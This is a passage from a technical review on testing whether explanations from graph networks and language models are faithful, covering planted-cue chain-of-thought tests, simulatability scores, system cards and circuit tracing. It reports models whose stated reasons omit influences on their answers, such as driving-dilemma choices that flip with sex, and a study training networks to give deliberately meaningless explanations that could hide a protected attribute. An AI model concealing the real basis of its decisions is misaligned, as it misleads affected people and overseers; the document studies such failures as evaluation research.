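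| PIGNN+P, Ba2Motif | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The last network classified every graph correctly, but removing its explanation almost never mattered. Across the 14 combinations of network and data that Christiansen and colleagues considered usable, a random subgraph did at least as well as the explanation in 3 cases on the first measure and 7 on the second. The study was preliminary, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but it still shows that a self-explainable design does not guarantee faithful explanations. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that a prototype network may be faithful to its prototypes but lose that faithfulness when it translates a prototype into particular nodes and links.

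#### Explanations that are too small

The weak results for comprehensiveness may have a theoretical cause. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) define a trivial explanation as the smallest part of a graph that gets the same label as the whole graph. They prove that several popular training objectives reach their optimum exactly when all explanations are trivial, assuming that the extractor either keeps or drops each link and that the network is always right. This happens because the objectives reward small subgraphs that preserve the label.

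Suppose a network classifies graphs by whether they contain any link, and its input is a triangle. One side of the triangle is a trivial explanation. If a tester deletes that side, the other two remain and the output is still yes. The explanation is perfectly sufficient but not necessary. Azzolin and colleagues combine the sufficiency and necessity scores with a harmonic mean, so its faithfulness is zero.

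The score of zero overstates the problem. "There is a link here" is a true and sufficient reason, just as high debt is for the lender's applicant, and combining the two tests differently would change the score. Their result about a second network, which checks whether every node has a neighbour, is more damaging. Whenever both networks output yes, they have the same trivial explanations, so a user can't tell from the explanations which rule is at work. The trivial explanations also fail to single out the isolated node when a graph has three nodes, only two of them connected, and the second network outputs no. Any of the three nodes, considered on its own, has no neighbour, so all three are equally good trivial explanations.

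Azzolin and colleagues also prove that trivial explanations work well for one family of tasks. If the rule is that a graph contains a certain pattern, the smallest subgraph with that pattern is enough for the prediction, whatever surrounds it. Predicting toxicity could be such a task, if it depends only on whether a molecule contains a certain group of atoms. An assessor should therefore check whether the rule has this form before relying on a small highlighted subgraph.

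#### Explanations that only encode the answer

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that the highlighted part of a graph may contain no reason for the network's answer, whereas a trivial explanation contains at least that. In their example, each graph has many red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and the network must determine whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then highlights the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier receives only the highlighted node and answers "yes" for violet and "no" for green.

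This network is always right, and its classifier receives only the explanation. Yet the explanation gives a green or violet node as the reason, even though every graph contains both. This is leakage again, through the choice of node instead of a decimal. The 2026 paper proves that five published designs can achieve the best possible accuracy and training score in this way.

The researchers then trained networks to give meaningless explanations, such as background pixels for digits or a punctuation mark for film reviews, by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded them. Of the 12 networks, 11 learned to give these explanations almost perfectly, and most were about as accurate as the unmanipulated versions. One network for film reviews got 82.6% right instead of 84.0%. A developer could use this method to hide the use of a protected attribute, but the paper also reports meaningless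 explanations that arose without any manipulation.

This gave the researchers explanations they knew to be false, which they could use to test the measures of faithfulness. The table shows the percentage of these explanations that each of two measures rejected, with ranges over three networks. The older measure randomly deletes links outside the highlighted part. The new one, called EST, allows any kind of change there.

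| Data | Deleting links | EST |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 0–11 | 48–49 |
| Digits | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 70–75 | 94–97 |
| Film reviews | 4–14 | 49–62 |

Deleting links fails on the first task because the answer depends on how many nodes there are of each colour, and this doesn't change when links are deleted. An auditor who used only this measure would approve nearly all of the false explanations. Azzolin and colleagues' own measure is much better but still misses about half of them on two of the four tasks.

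#### Scrambling the concepts and explaining twice

Many studies compare explanations with a known correct answer, but *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that one rarely exists outside artificial data. In *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) use known answers where they can and otherwise rely on tests that don't need them. They applied the ten measures in their framework, AIM, to five kinds of network on six data sets.

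On the artificial Ba2Motif graphs, a post-hoc method's explanations of an ordinary network scored 0.51 for overlap with the correct shape, where 1 is a perfect match. Three networks with built-in prototypes or similar patterns scored 0.49, 0.33 and 0.33. Proszewska and Siddharth conclude that interpretable parts don't guarantee good explanations. But they had to use outside methods to turn the built-in patterns into highlighted nodes, so some of the error may come from those methods.

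Another of Proszewska and Siddharth's tests doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. They altered the patterns that the networks had learned and generated the explanations again. If a network relies on its patterns, the explanations of its decisions should change considerably, but they changed little. They suspect that the networks don't use the patterns as intended.

A test that takes less computation is to run the network on its own explanation. If the highlighted part contains the reason for the answer, the network should highlight the same part again. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, study why networks often fail this test. A graph network scores a link using information that the link's two nodes have collected from their neighbours. When the first explanation gives some neighbours less weight, the scores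 of the remaining links can change. On artificial graphs, this mostly affected links that didn't matter for the answer, while the important ones kept their scores.

That pattern changed when the training pushed too hard for short explanations. Accuracy was about 95% to 97% with mild pressure but fell to about 93% and then 81% as the pressure increased, and the scores of important links became unstable. Tai and colleagues propose lowering the score of any link whose score changes on the second run. With their formula at a strength of 1, a link that scores 0.9 and then 0.3 drops to 0.36, while one that scores 0.8 both times stays at 0.8 and now ranks higher.

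An explanation can pass this test without being faithful. Suppose the extractor in the coloured example receives only the green node. It counts zero red and zero blue nodes, so it highlights green again and passes. If it receives only the violet node, the counts are also tied, and it tries to highlight a green node that isn't there. The test would therefore expose half of the false explanations, until someone added a rule to highlight whatever is present when the counts are tied.

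### A testable criterion for inherent explainability

In each of these failures, someone verified a fact about one part of the model and treated it as a fact about the whole. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a criterion that would rule this out. They represent a model as a diagram of calculations and divide it into parts. For each part, and for each point where parts combine, the developer must state a hypothesis about what it does and give evidence that the hypothesis is true. A model is inherently explainable if such an account covers everything from the inputs to the output.

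The lender's model passes easily. Let D be 1 if the applicant has high debt or a missed payment, and let C be 1 if she has short employment. Then

score = 0.1 + 0.5D + 0.1C + 0.2DC

One hypothesis describes how the model computes D, and another how it combines D with C. The table's eight rows are the evidence for both. Evidence can be a mathematical derivation, as here, or an experiment in which someone removes or changes part of the model and observes the effect. Merry and colleagues also apply the criterion to PREDICT, a statistical model of heart-disease risk that doctors in New Zealand use, and conclude that it is inherently explainable.

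The coverage rule is the most useful part of the proposal. In the coloured example, the developer would have to say what the extractor does. The hypothesis that it selects the nodes that matter would fail as soon as someone changed the number of blue nodes, and the true hypothesis, that it counts red and blue nodes, would reveal the trick. The rule is also hard to satisfy. A self-explaining neural network would need a tested account of the network that computes the relevances, which is usually the largest and least readable part, so such a model might never pass. Merry and colleagues present the criterion as sufficient but not necessary (although one of their definitions says "if and only if"), so they don't conclude that a model that fails it is unexplainable.

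Merry and colleagues call a claim verifiable if there is a method, "accepted by the intended audience as epistemically adequate", for determining whether it describes the model accurately. Standards of proof vary by community, and they compare this variation to peer review. But an audience can accept a bad method. If the lender's applicants trust the lender, a signed statement might count as verification. Auditors who accepted the link-deletion test would have approved nearly all the false explanations of the coloured graphs.

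Merry and colleagues have a partial answer. Their definition of "explainable" separately requires the account to be accurate, so an audience can't make a false hypothesis true by accepting it. Once everyone has agreed on a method, its result doesn't depend on them either. But people can observe accuracy only through some method, and the criterion still depends on which method the audience accepts. It is still an improvement on "we know it when we see it", because people can debate and test a named method.

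Merry and colleagues' medical analogy has a related difficulty. A patient can understand that a drug slows the heart, and a pharmacologist can check the trials. If the patient is the intended audience, she accepts the method mostly because she trusts the pharmacologist. For the lender's letters, it seems better to name both the applicants who must understand the hypothesis and the experts who must accept the evidence as audiences. The method should also have already caught explanations known to be false, a requirement that the 2026 experiments with planted explanations make possible.

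### The order of the tests

An assessor can start with the tests that need only the design documents and leave the most laborious until last, because an early failure often makes the later tests unnecessary. Before relying on a pass at the third or fourth step, she should plant a few false explanations and check that her tests reject them.

1. Trace the wiring. The model fails if the output has a route around the explanation, as in the lung-nodule networks whose diagnosis didn't pass through the attribute scores.
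2. Look for hidden information about the answer. In a concept model, leakage appears as ratings that are correct when rounded but predict much better unrounded. In a graph network, it appears as highlighted nodes that occur in every graph, whatever the answer.
3. Keep the cited part and change everything else in as many realistic ways as possible. The explanation fails if the decision changes while the cited part stays the same.
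4. Remove the cited part and compare the effect with that of removing a random part of the same size. If the random part matters as much, the explanation has not identified what the decision depended on. A second sufficient reason can also cause this result, so the assessor should remove likely reasons together before she rejects the explanation.
5. Scramble the learned concepts or prototypes. If the explanations stay nearly the same, they probably don't describe how the model uses those concepts.
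6. Explain the same case twice, once from a slightly altered input and once from the explanation alone. A failure is a different explanation for an unchanged decision, which means that at least some of the cited features are unreliable.
7. List every part of the model for which nobody has tested a hypothesis. If the list includes the extractor or the network that computes the relevances, the developer can claim that the last step is interpretable, but not the model.

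## Testing the reasons a language model gives for its answers

Suppose the lender replaces its small credit model with a large language model, which reads each application and writes the decision and the letter. An assessor now has no concept ratings or prototypes to inspect, because one network produces every word. Researchers have mostly tested such explanations from outside, by changing what the model reads and checking whether the reasons it gave fit its new output.

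### Planting an influence

One way to catch a false explanation is to know in advance what will sway the model. Miles Turpin and colleagues tried this in 2023 on chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes how Turpin's team put a suggested answer in the question, used worked examples in which the answer was always A, or edited the question to invite a stereotype. An explanation failed if the change altered the model's answer and the chain of thought didn't mention it. For example, a model might correctly reason that 3! is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, but write "3! = 3" when the user suggests that the answer is 3, without mentioning the suggestion.

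Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports that one of their cues was a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. The title of the Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, states its finding.

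A tester could do the same to the lender's model by taking an application that the model grants and adding a note saying that the branch manager expects a refusal.

| Decision with the note | Reasons in the letter | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The note | The letter reports this influence |
| Refusal | Only the applicant's finances | The letter leaves out something that changed the decision |
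| Loan | Any | Nothing about whether the letter would report an influence, since the note had none |

She would have to run both versions of the application several times to rule out chance. Even then, a letter that leaves out the note doesn't show that the model concealed it. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise such a cue, and so shouldn't be expected to mention it. In that case the model might not have been dishonest, but the applicant would still have received the wrong reasons.

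Tests that plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it are more often uninformative than they used to be. Harry Mayne and colleagues point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models increasingly resist these cues, so the tests find fewer unfaithful explanations whether or not the explanations have improved. A vendor who reports that a test found none should therefore also report how many answers the cues changed. A model that admits to one planted cue may still leave out others.

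Other tests use ordinary changes to the input instead of suspicious hints. Pepa Atanasova and colleagues (2023) inserted words into a text and failed the explanation if a word changed the answer but didn't appear in the explanation. They acknowledge that an inserted word can change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text. An explanation that cites only that part may then be right.

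The study of visual language models, which answer questions about images, applies this idea to photographs. Researchers removed one object, such as a backpack, from each photograph and asked eight models the same question before and after. The models' explanations sometimes left out objects whose removal had a large effect on the answer and mentioned objects whose removal had a small one. Explanations written after the answer matched these effects more closely than chains of thought written before it.

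A simple pass rate can hide how often a model's explanations leave out an object that affected its answer. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, a model fails on an image only if removing an object changes its answer and its explanations don't mention that object. A model whose answer changes on 5 of 100 images scores 95% even if it never mentions the object in those 5 cases. The researchers therefore also report how often the models mentioned the object when the answer changed. In a manual check of 141 examples from their automatic tools, the edit and its description were correct in 124, and the judgment of whether an explanation mentioned the object was correct in 130.

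### What consistent answers leave open

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that no test of this kind measures faithfulness. A faithful explanation reflects the process that produced the answer, but the tests only compare a model's outputs with each other. They measure self-consistency, which Parcalabescu and Frank consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. For example, a model might use separate sets of weights for answering and for explaining. Training could make its explanations consistent with its answers on every question a tester asks, even though the process that produced the explanations played no part in producing the answers.

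Parcalabescu and Frank also ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely from test to test, partly because the tests examine different things. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023), for instance, put a mistake into a model's chain of thought and checked whether the final answer changed. But chains of thought improved performance only slightly in their experiments, so a model could often ignore the mistake and answer directly from the question.

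Disagreements between measures of faithfulness have practical consequences. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two such measures to choose which of a model's own explanations to include as examples in later prompts. The measures could disagree substantially, so the explanations chosen depended on which measure was used. Using the explanations with the highest faithfulness scores improved performance slightly on average, but reduced it for some combinations of measure, task and model.

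Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how well the two sets of contributions agree. If the lender's letter cites only short employment, its wording will probably depend mostly on that part of the application. The refusal depends at least as much on the debt and the missed payment, so the letter would score badly. A letter might also lose points unfairly for addressing the applicant by name, because the name affects the wording but shouldn't affect the decision. Parcalabescu and Frank regard measuring faithfulness as an unsolved problem and don't claim that CC-SHAP does it.

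Their objection is convincing against the claim that these tests reveal how a model reached its answer, since showing that would require checks against its internal activations. It matters less for claims about what the model would do. The lender's applicant mainly wants to know what would happen if she changed her application, so she needs to find out whether the letter is consistent with the model's later decisions.

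### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues measure how much an explanation helps someone predict the model. First, a model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a related question, and predicts how the first model will answer the related one. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then put the related question to the first model and check the predictions. Normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is

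NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the share of predictions that were wrong without the explanation. An NSG of 1 means the explanation corrected all of them, 0 means it made no difference to accuracy, and a negative number means it lowered accuracy.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there for less than three years, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's focused on her low salary and junior position, given her age and education. A related question described a similar woman with a postgraduate degree who had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that she would leave. All the predictors correctly predicted each model's answer to this related question when they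 had that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

The February 2026 study covers 18 models and seven datasets. Six datasets contain records about people, which the models used to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, resignations, income or the success of a bank's marketing. The seventh contains dilemmas for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Every question has two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and averaged the results over five predictor models. Some of the results are below, in percent.

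| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |

Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also a small model. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Explanations given with high stated confidence raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for those given with low confidence, even though the confident answers were not correct more often.

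Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong when given it. In the ten models they report figures for, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the predictors might have been wrong in some of these cases without any explanation. Measuring how often the explanation caused the errors would require subtracting the cases in which all five were also wrong without it.

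The clearest failure comes from the driving dilemmas. In one, a car carrying four men could continue into a barrier and kill them, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. The stated principle predicts the same choice in both versions, so it can't be the whole explanation. However, each model answered each question only once in the main experiment, and GPT-5.2 described its choice in another dilemma as arbitrary. A tester should therefore repeat both versions before concluding that sex decided the outcome.

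The study found little sign that models generally hide their use of sensitive attributes, although such cases suggest that they might. When Mayne and colleagues changed someone's race, sex or age in the income questions, highly misleading explanations were about as common as when they didn't. They were 1.4 or 1.6 times as common when education changed (the paper gives both figures). Individual explanations could still leave out something important. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white woman who had never married and a low one for a divorced black woman, both managers. Its explanation for the first prediction mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both features changed at once, the example doesn't show which of them mattered.

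### Scoring the lender's letters

NSG is easy to calculate for the lender's original credit model. The applicant has all three warning signs: high debt (A), a missed payment (B) and short employment (C). That leaves seven other combinations to predict, and the model refuses five of them. If she knows only that the model refused her, she might guess "refused" every time and be right on 5 of 7. The table shows her results if she instead takes each letter to state the model's complete rule.

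| Letter | Combinations she gets wrong | Accuracy | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | None of the signs; C | 5/7 | |
| "Because of high debt" | B; B and C | 5/7 | 0 |
| "High debt or a missed payment is enough" | | 7/7 | 1 |
| "Because of short employment" | A; B; C; A and B | 3/7 | −1 |

For the last letter, NSG is (3/7 − 5/7) / (1 − 5/7) = −1. This letter had higher comprehensiveness, calculated on the refusal score, than the one about high debt, but its NSG is lower. The letter about debt is better for someone who wants to predict decisions.

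That letter scored zero because its effects cancelled out. It corrected two wrong guesses, about people with no warning signs and people with only short employment, and made two right ones wrong, about people who had missed a payment but had no high debt. An average can hide such differences between groups, and an applicant who relies on the letter may be in the group it misleads.

### How the set-up changes the score

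The same letters get different scores if the tester chooses other related applications or another way of guessing without the letter.

| Related applications | Guess without the letter | "High debt" | "Short employment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | Always "refused" (5/7 right) | 0 | −1 |
| All seven | Coin toss (1/2 right on average) | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| The six that differ in one or two signs | Always "refused" (5/6 right) | −1 | −3 |
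| The three that differ in one sign | Always "refused" (3/3 right) | Undefined | Undefined |

The letter that states the full rule scores 1 in the first three rows. In the last row, no letter can improve on the guesses, and the formula divides by zero. So an NSG score means little without a description of the related questions and the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues chose their related questions to avoid several problems in earlier work. Changing one feature at a time misses how features combine. Editing features freely can produce impossible people. One existing method changed a woman's age to her thirties but still listed her as having reached menopause at 40 or later. And if the related question is too different, predicting the answer takes knowledge that no explanation of the original answer would contain. For example, a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because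 a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. Predicting whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill also requires knowing what the model believes about dollar bills.

The researchers therefore used real records that differed from the original in at most two features, and made sure the correct answers varied. This works well for tables of data, but it's less clear what to do with free text, where no dataset supplies such closely matched examples. On questions about social stereotypes, altered by a language model, NSG was only 9.4% for one model and 2.9% for another.

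The results also depend on the choice of predictor. Explanations improved the accuracy of the two strongest predictors by about 5 percentage points and that of the three weaker ones by 11 or 12. When the model's answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. Part of the gain therefore came from reducing this error, and it would be useful to compare the predictors with a rule that always predicts the original answer. The predictors agreed fairly well about which models had the better explanations (Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect), so the comparisons between models are more dependable than the scores.

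Random variation also limits the NSG, because nobody can reliably predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. To measure this limit, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer. This predictor would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual scores were about 35%. Random variation therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

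### Predictive value and faithfulness

An explanation might help a predictor simply because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease or incomes. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the leading models of the five families, NSG averaged 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with the replacements. The models' own explanations gave a higher NSG in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the replacement came from a stronger model.

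Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage seems real but small, because an outsider's explanation, which can't have come from inside the model, supplies about nine tenths of the predictive value. An NSG of 30% is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the model's own reasoning. The difference between the model's score and the outsider's is more informative.

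The difference might not require introspection either. The other model was explaining its own answer, and two models can give the same answer for different reasons, as with the employee who might leave. If a model has learned that short service predicts resignations, this can influence both its answer and its explanation, even if the explanation doesn't draw on any record of how the model produced the answer. The explanation would be faithful to the model's general tendencies, which is useful, but it could still be wrong about the particular case.

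A chain of thought is not necessarily a better record. Among the Qwen models, explanations written for users were more predictive than the raw chains of thought, which were on average more than five times as long. This fits the finding about photographs, where explanations written after the answer did better. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a short explanation focuses on the important features, which a predictor may struggle to find in a long chain of thought.

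NSG seems to measure one part of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation represents what the model would do. It can't show that the explanation is right about what the model did. It also doesn't show whether models would be as informative if they had a reason to mislead, which Mayne and colleagues call an important unanswered question.

### The case against existing tests

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness aren't suitable for self-explanations. They argue that language models violate all three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind such tests.

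- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But one language model can give different answers and explanations when it reads the same prompt twice.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But deleting a comma can change a language model's answer, although a person would hardly notice the difference.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. But a language model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still report a sentiment after a tester has removed every word that expresses one.

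They add that unnatural edits can cause odd behaviour, such as a refusal to answer, and that asking a model for an explanation can change its decision.

The calculation of the ideal predictor's score shows that repeated runs deal with much of the first problem. Sensitivity to commas is not obviously a fault in the test. If deleting a comma turned the lender's refusal into a loan, a letter that blamed the applicant's debt would have left out something the decision depended on. To find out whether the debt matters as well, a tester can compare the effects of editing the debt with those of editing the punctuation. Similarly, the researchers who removed objects from photographs ran images through the same editing software without removing anything, and found that this changed the answers less than removing objects did.

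The third argument is a good reason not to rely on deleting words one at a time. It is weaker against NSG with real records, which contain no gaps or strange wording. NSG also doesn't assume that features contribute independently. For example, the letter that states the lender's either-or rule gets a perfect score, although high debt adds nothing once there is a missed payment. Herrewijnen and colleagues set such predictive tests aside in a footnote because they consider them rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

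If asking for an explanation changes the decision, the tester should use the same prompt the lender uses. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that tests account for random variation, sensitivity to wording and the model's background knowledge. Their arguments support improving these tests, but don't show that testing self-explanations is pointless.

### Training for faithful explanations

If researchers can measure faithfulness, they can also try to train for it, but nobody has a set of true explanations to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, constructed approximate ones. They hid each word of a text in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's answer fell. They then used the word that caused the largest drop as the explanation to train on. For "I hate waking up early",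 which the model classifies as negative, that word might be "hate".

Doi and colleagues trained two language models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to explain their answers in one of three styles: naming the word behind the answer, rewriting the text with that word hidden, or changing the text so that the answer would flip (for example, to "I love waking up early"). An explanation counted as faithful if following it changed the model's answer. After training, faithfulness scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. These results are for classifying the sentiment of short messages.

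| Style | 7 billion: before | After | 13 billion: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 0.120 | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.255 |
| Hide the word | 0.102 | 0.271 | 0.110 | 0.204 |
| Flip the answer | 0.173 | 0.241 | 0.303 | 0.595 |

Training the models on the correct answers to the tasks mostly had little effect or lowered the scores, so the improvement came from the explanations. These gains also carried over to some new situations. Models trained on one-word explanations usually did better when they could cite several words. Doi and colleagues report signs of improvement on tasks outside the training, and consistent improvement across the three styles. For example, a model that had learned to name influential words also became better at editing a text to flip its own answer, which suggests that it learned more than a format.

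The low scores don't mean that most of the explanations were bad. When Doi and colleagues hid the most influential word in a sample of messages, the smaller model's answer changed only 34% of the time. Perfect one-word explanations would score about the same, so the trained model's 30% is close to the limit. Similarly, every one-word explanation of the lender's refusal fails this test, because removing any one of the applicant's warning signs leaves the refusal in place. The test also resembles the method that produced the training data, so it is a weak independent check. NSG or a test with planted influences would give better evidence that the explanations had become more faithful.

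Ordinary training may help too. Mayne and colleagues measured NSG at successive stages of the training of Olmo 3, an open family of models. NSG stayed flat or fell while the models learned from large collections of text, and generally rose during the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Mayne and colleagues also suggest rewarding models directly for a high NSG. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a related kind of training, based on simulating a model's answers to counterfactual inputs. Anyone who trains a model this way needs to use different predictors and kinds of questions in the final assessment, because the model could have learned to write whatever helps the predictors used in training.

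### What developers report

A buyer might not find such an assessment in a model's system card, the document in which the developer describes the tests done before release. Mayne and colleagues quote the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They offer NSG as a way to fill that gap.

Other evaluations in a system card are a poor substitute for testing the reasons a model gives. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that monitoring a model's chain of thought misses any reasoning that never appears in the text. It adds that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports no new concerning alignment properties.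 This is a judgment about the model's behavior, and a well-behaved model can still give wrong reasons for its answers.

The lender could not rely on a good faithfulness score on a card alone, because a model's score can vary between tasks. In Mayne and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of 33.7% over all seven datasets, but −30.4% on the driving dilemmas. The lender would need to run the test on loan applications, with the prompt and model version that it uses to write its letters.

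## Comparing self-explanations with the model's internal workings

The lender can test whether its language model's letters predict later decisions, but that test doesn't show whether a letter describes the computation behind the decision. Lindsey and colleagues examined what Claude 3.5 Haiku computed when adding, and found that its explanation about carrying the one was false. An assessor with full access to a model could also examine its computation, and might hope to find there the true account that behavioural tests don't provide.

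### Replacing Texas with California

At each layer, a language model represents every word it reads as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers break activations down into features, patterns of activity that seem to stand for something, such as Texas. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others. In the graph, a Texas feature became active before the answer, which suggests that the model went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

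The graph was only a hypothesis, because the model could also have learned to go straight from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues therefore replaced the Texas feature with a California feature, and the model answered Sacramento, which a direct link from Dallas to Austin would not predict. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use this experiment as their standard for verifying an explanation. The explanation predicts what will happen when someone changes the state it describes, and the model's answer can prove it wrong.

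Interventions of this kind can also identify reasons that some of the behavioural tests missed. Deleting one warning sign at a time made both of the applicant's real reasons look irrelevant. Suppose the lender's original credit model first works out D (high debt or a missed payment) and C (short employment), each 0 or 1, and computes the score from them. If a tester sets D to 0, the score drops to 0.2 and the model grants the loan. Setting C to 0 leaves the score at 0.6, and the model still refuses the loan. These two interventions show that the refusal depended on D and not on C. But the tester has to know where D is, and finding it in a large network takes most of the effort.

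### The substitute model and the labour

A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers can't read features directly off the network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address this by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate some of the model's components using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then replace those components with the transcoder, and the graph describes the resulting replacement model.

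The replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those on which the original was most confident. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the two models' outputs match exactly, but they warn that the models may still reach that output by different mechanisms.

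*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates one such difference in a small logical model whose workings were known in advance. A transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that produces the same outputs, and the usual training penalty for having many active features can encourage this. In the Dallas case, that error would have hidden the step through Texas, but the graph did contain this step, so the finding still holds. However, the absence of an intermediate step from a graph is weak evidence that the model took none.

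The swap to California makes the result less dependent on the replacement model, because the original model gave the answer "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld point out that some dependence remains, since the researchers swapped the transcoder's features. Ameisen and colleagues found that such experiments generally agreed with their graphs across many prompts, with some deviations.

Every prompt also needs its own graph. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graphs to about a tenth of their nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which a person has to interpret. A lender that sends out thousands of letters could realistically trace a small sample of them at most.

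### Training a model to report its internals

This labour would matter less if a model could report the results of such experiments itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question:

- What kind of input activates a given feature? If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
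- How would the output change if someone replaced part of an activation? For example, the model reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of". The answer may change from France to Italy.
- How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without a hint such as "Hint: B"?

The researchers took the correct answers for training from existing feature labels and the results of the experiments. They scored answers to the second and third questions by whether they matched the actual result. They scored feature descriptions in two ways. A language model judged how similar each description was to the existing label, and its judgments agreed with human ones about 81% of the time. A second model, the simulator, used the description to predict where in a text the feature would be active, and the score was the correlation between the predicted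 and actual activity.

The table shows how well several models described the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The last column gives scores on a harder test, in which the models described whole activations after training only on single features. All scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | Similarity to existing labels | Simulator score, single features | Simulator score, whole activations |
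|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

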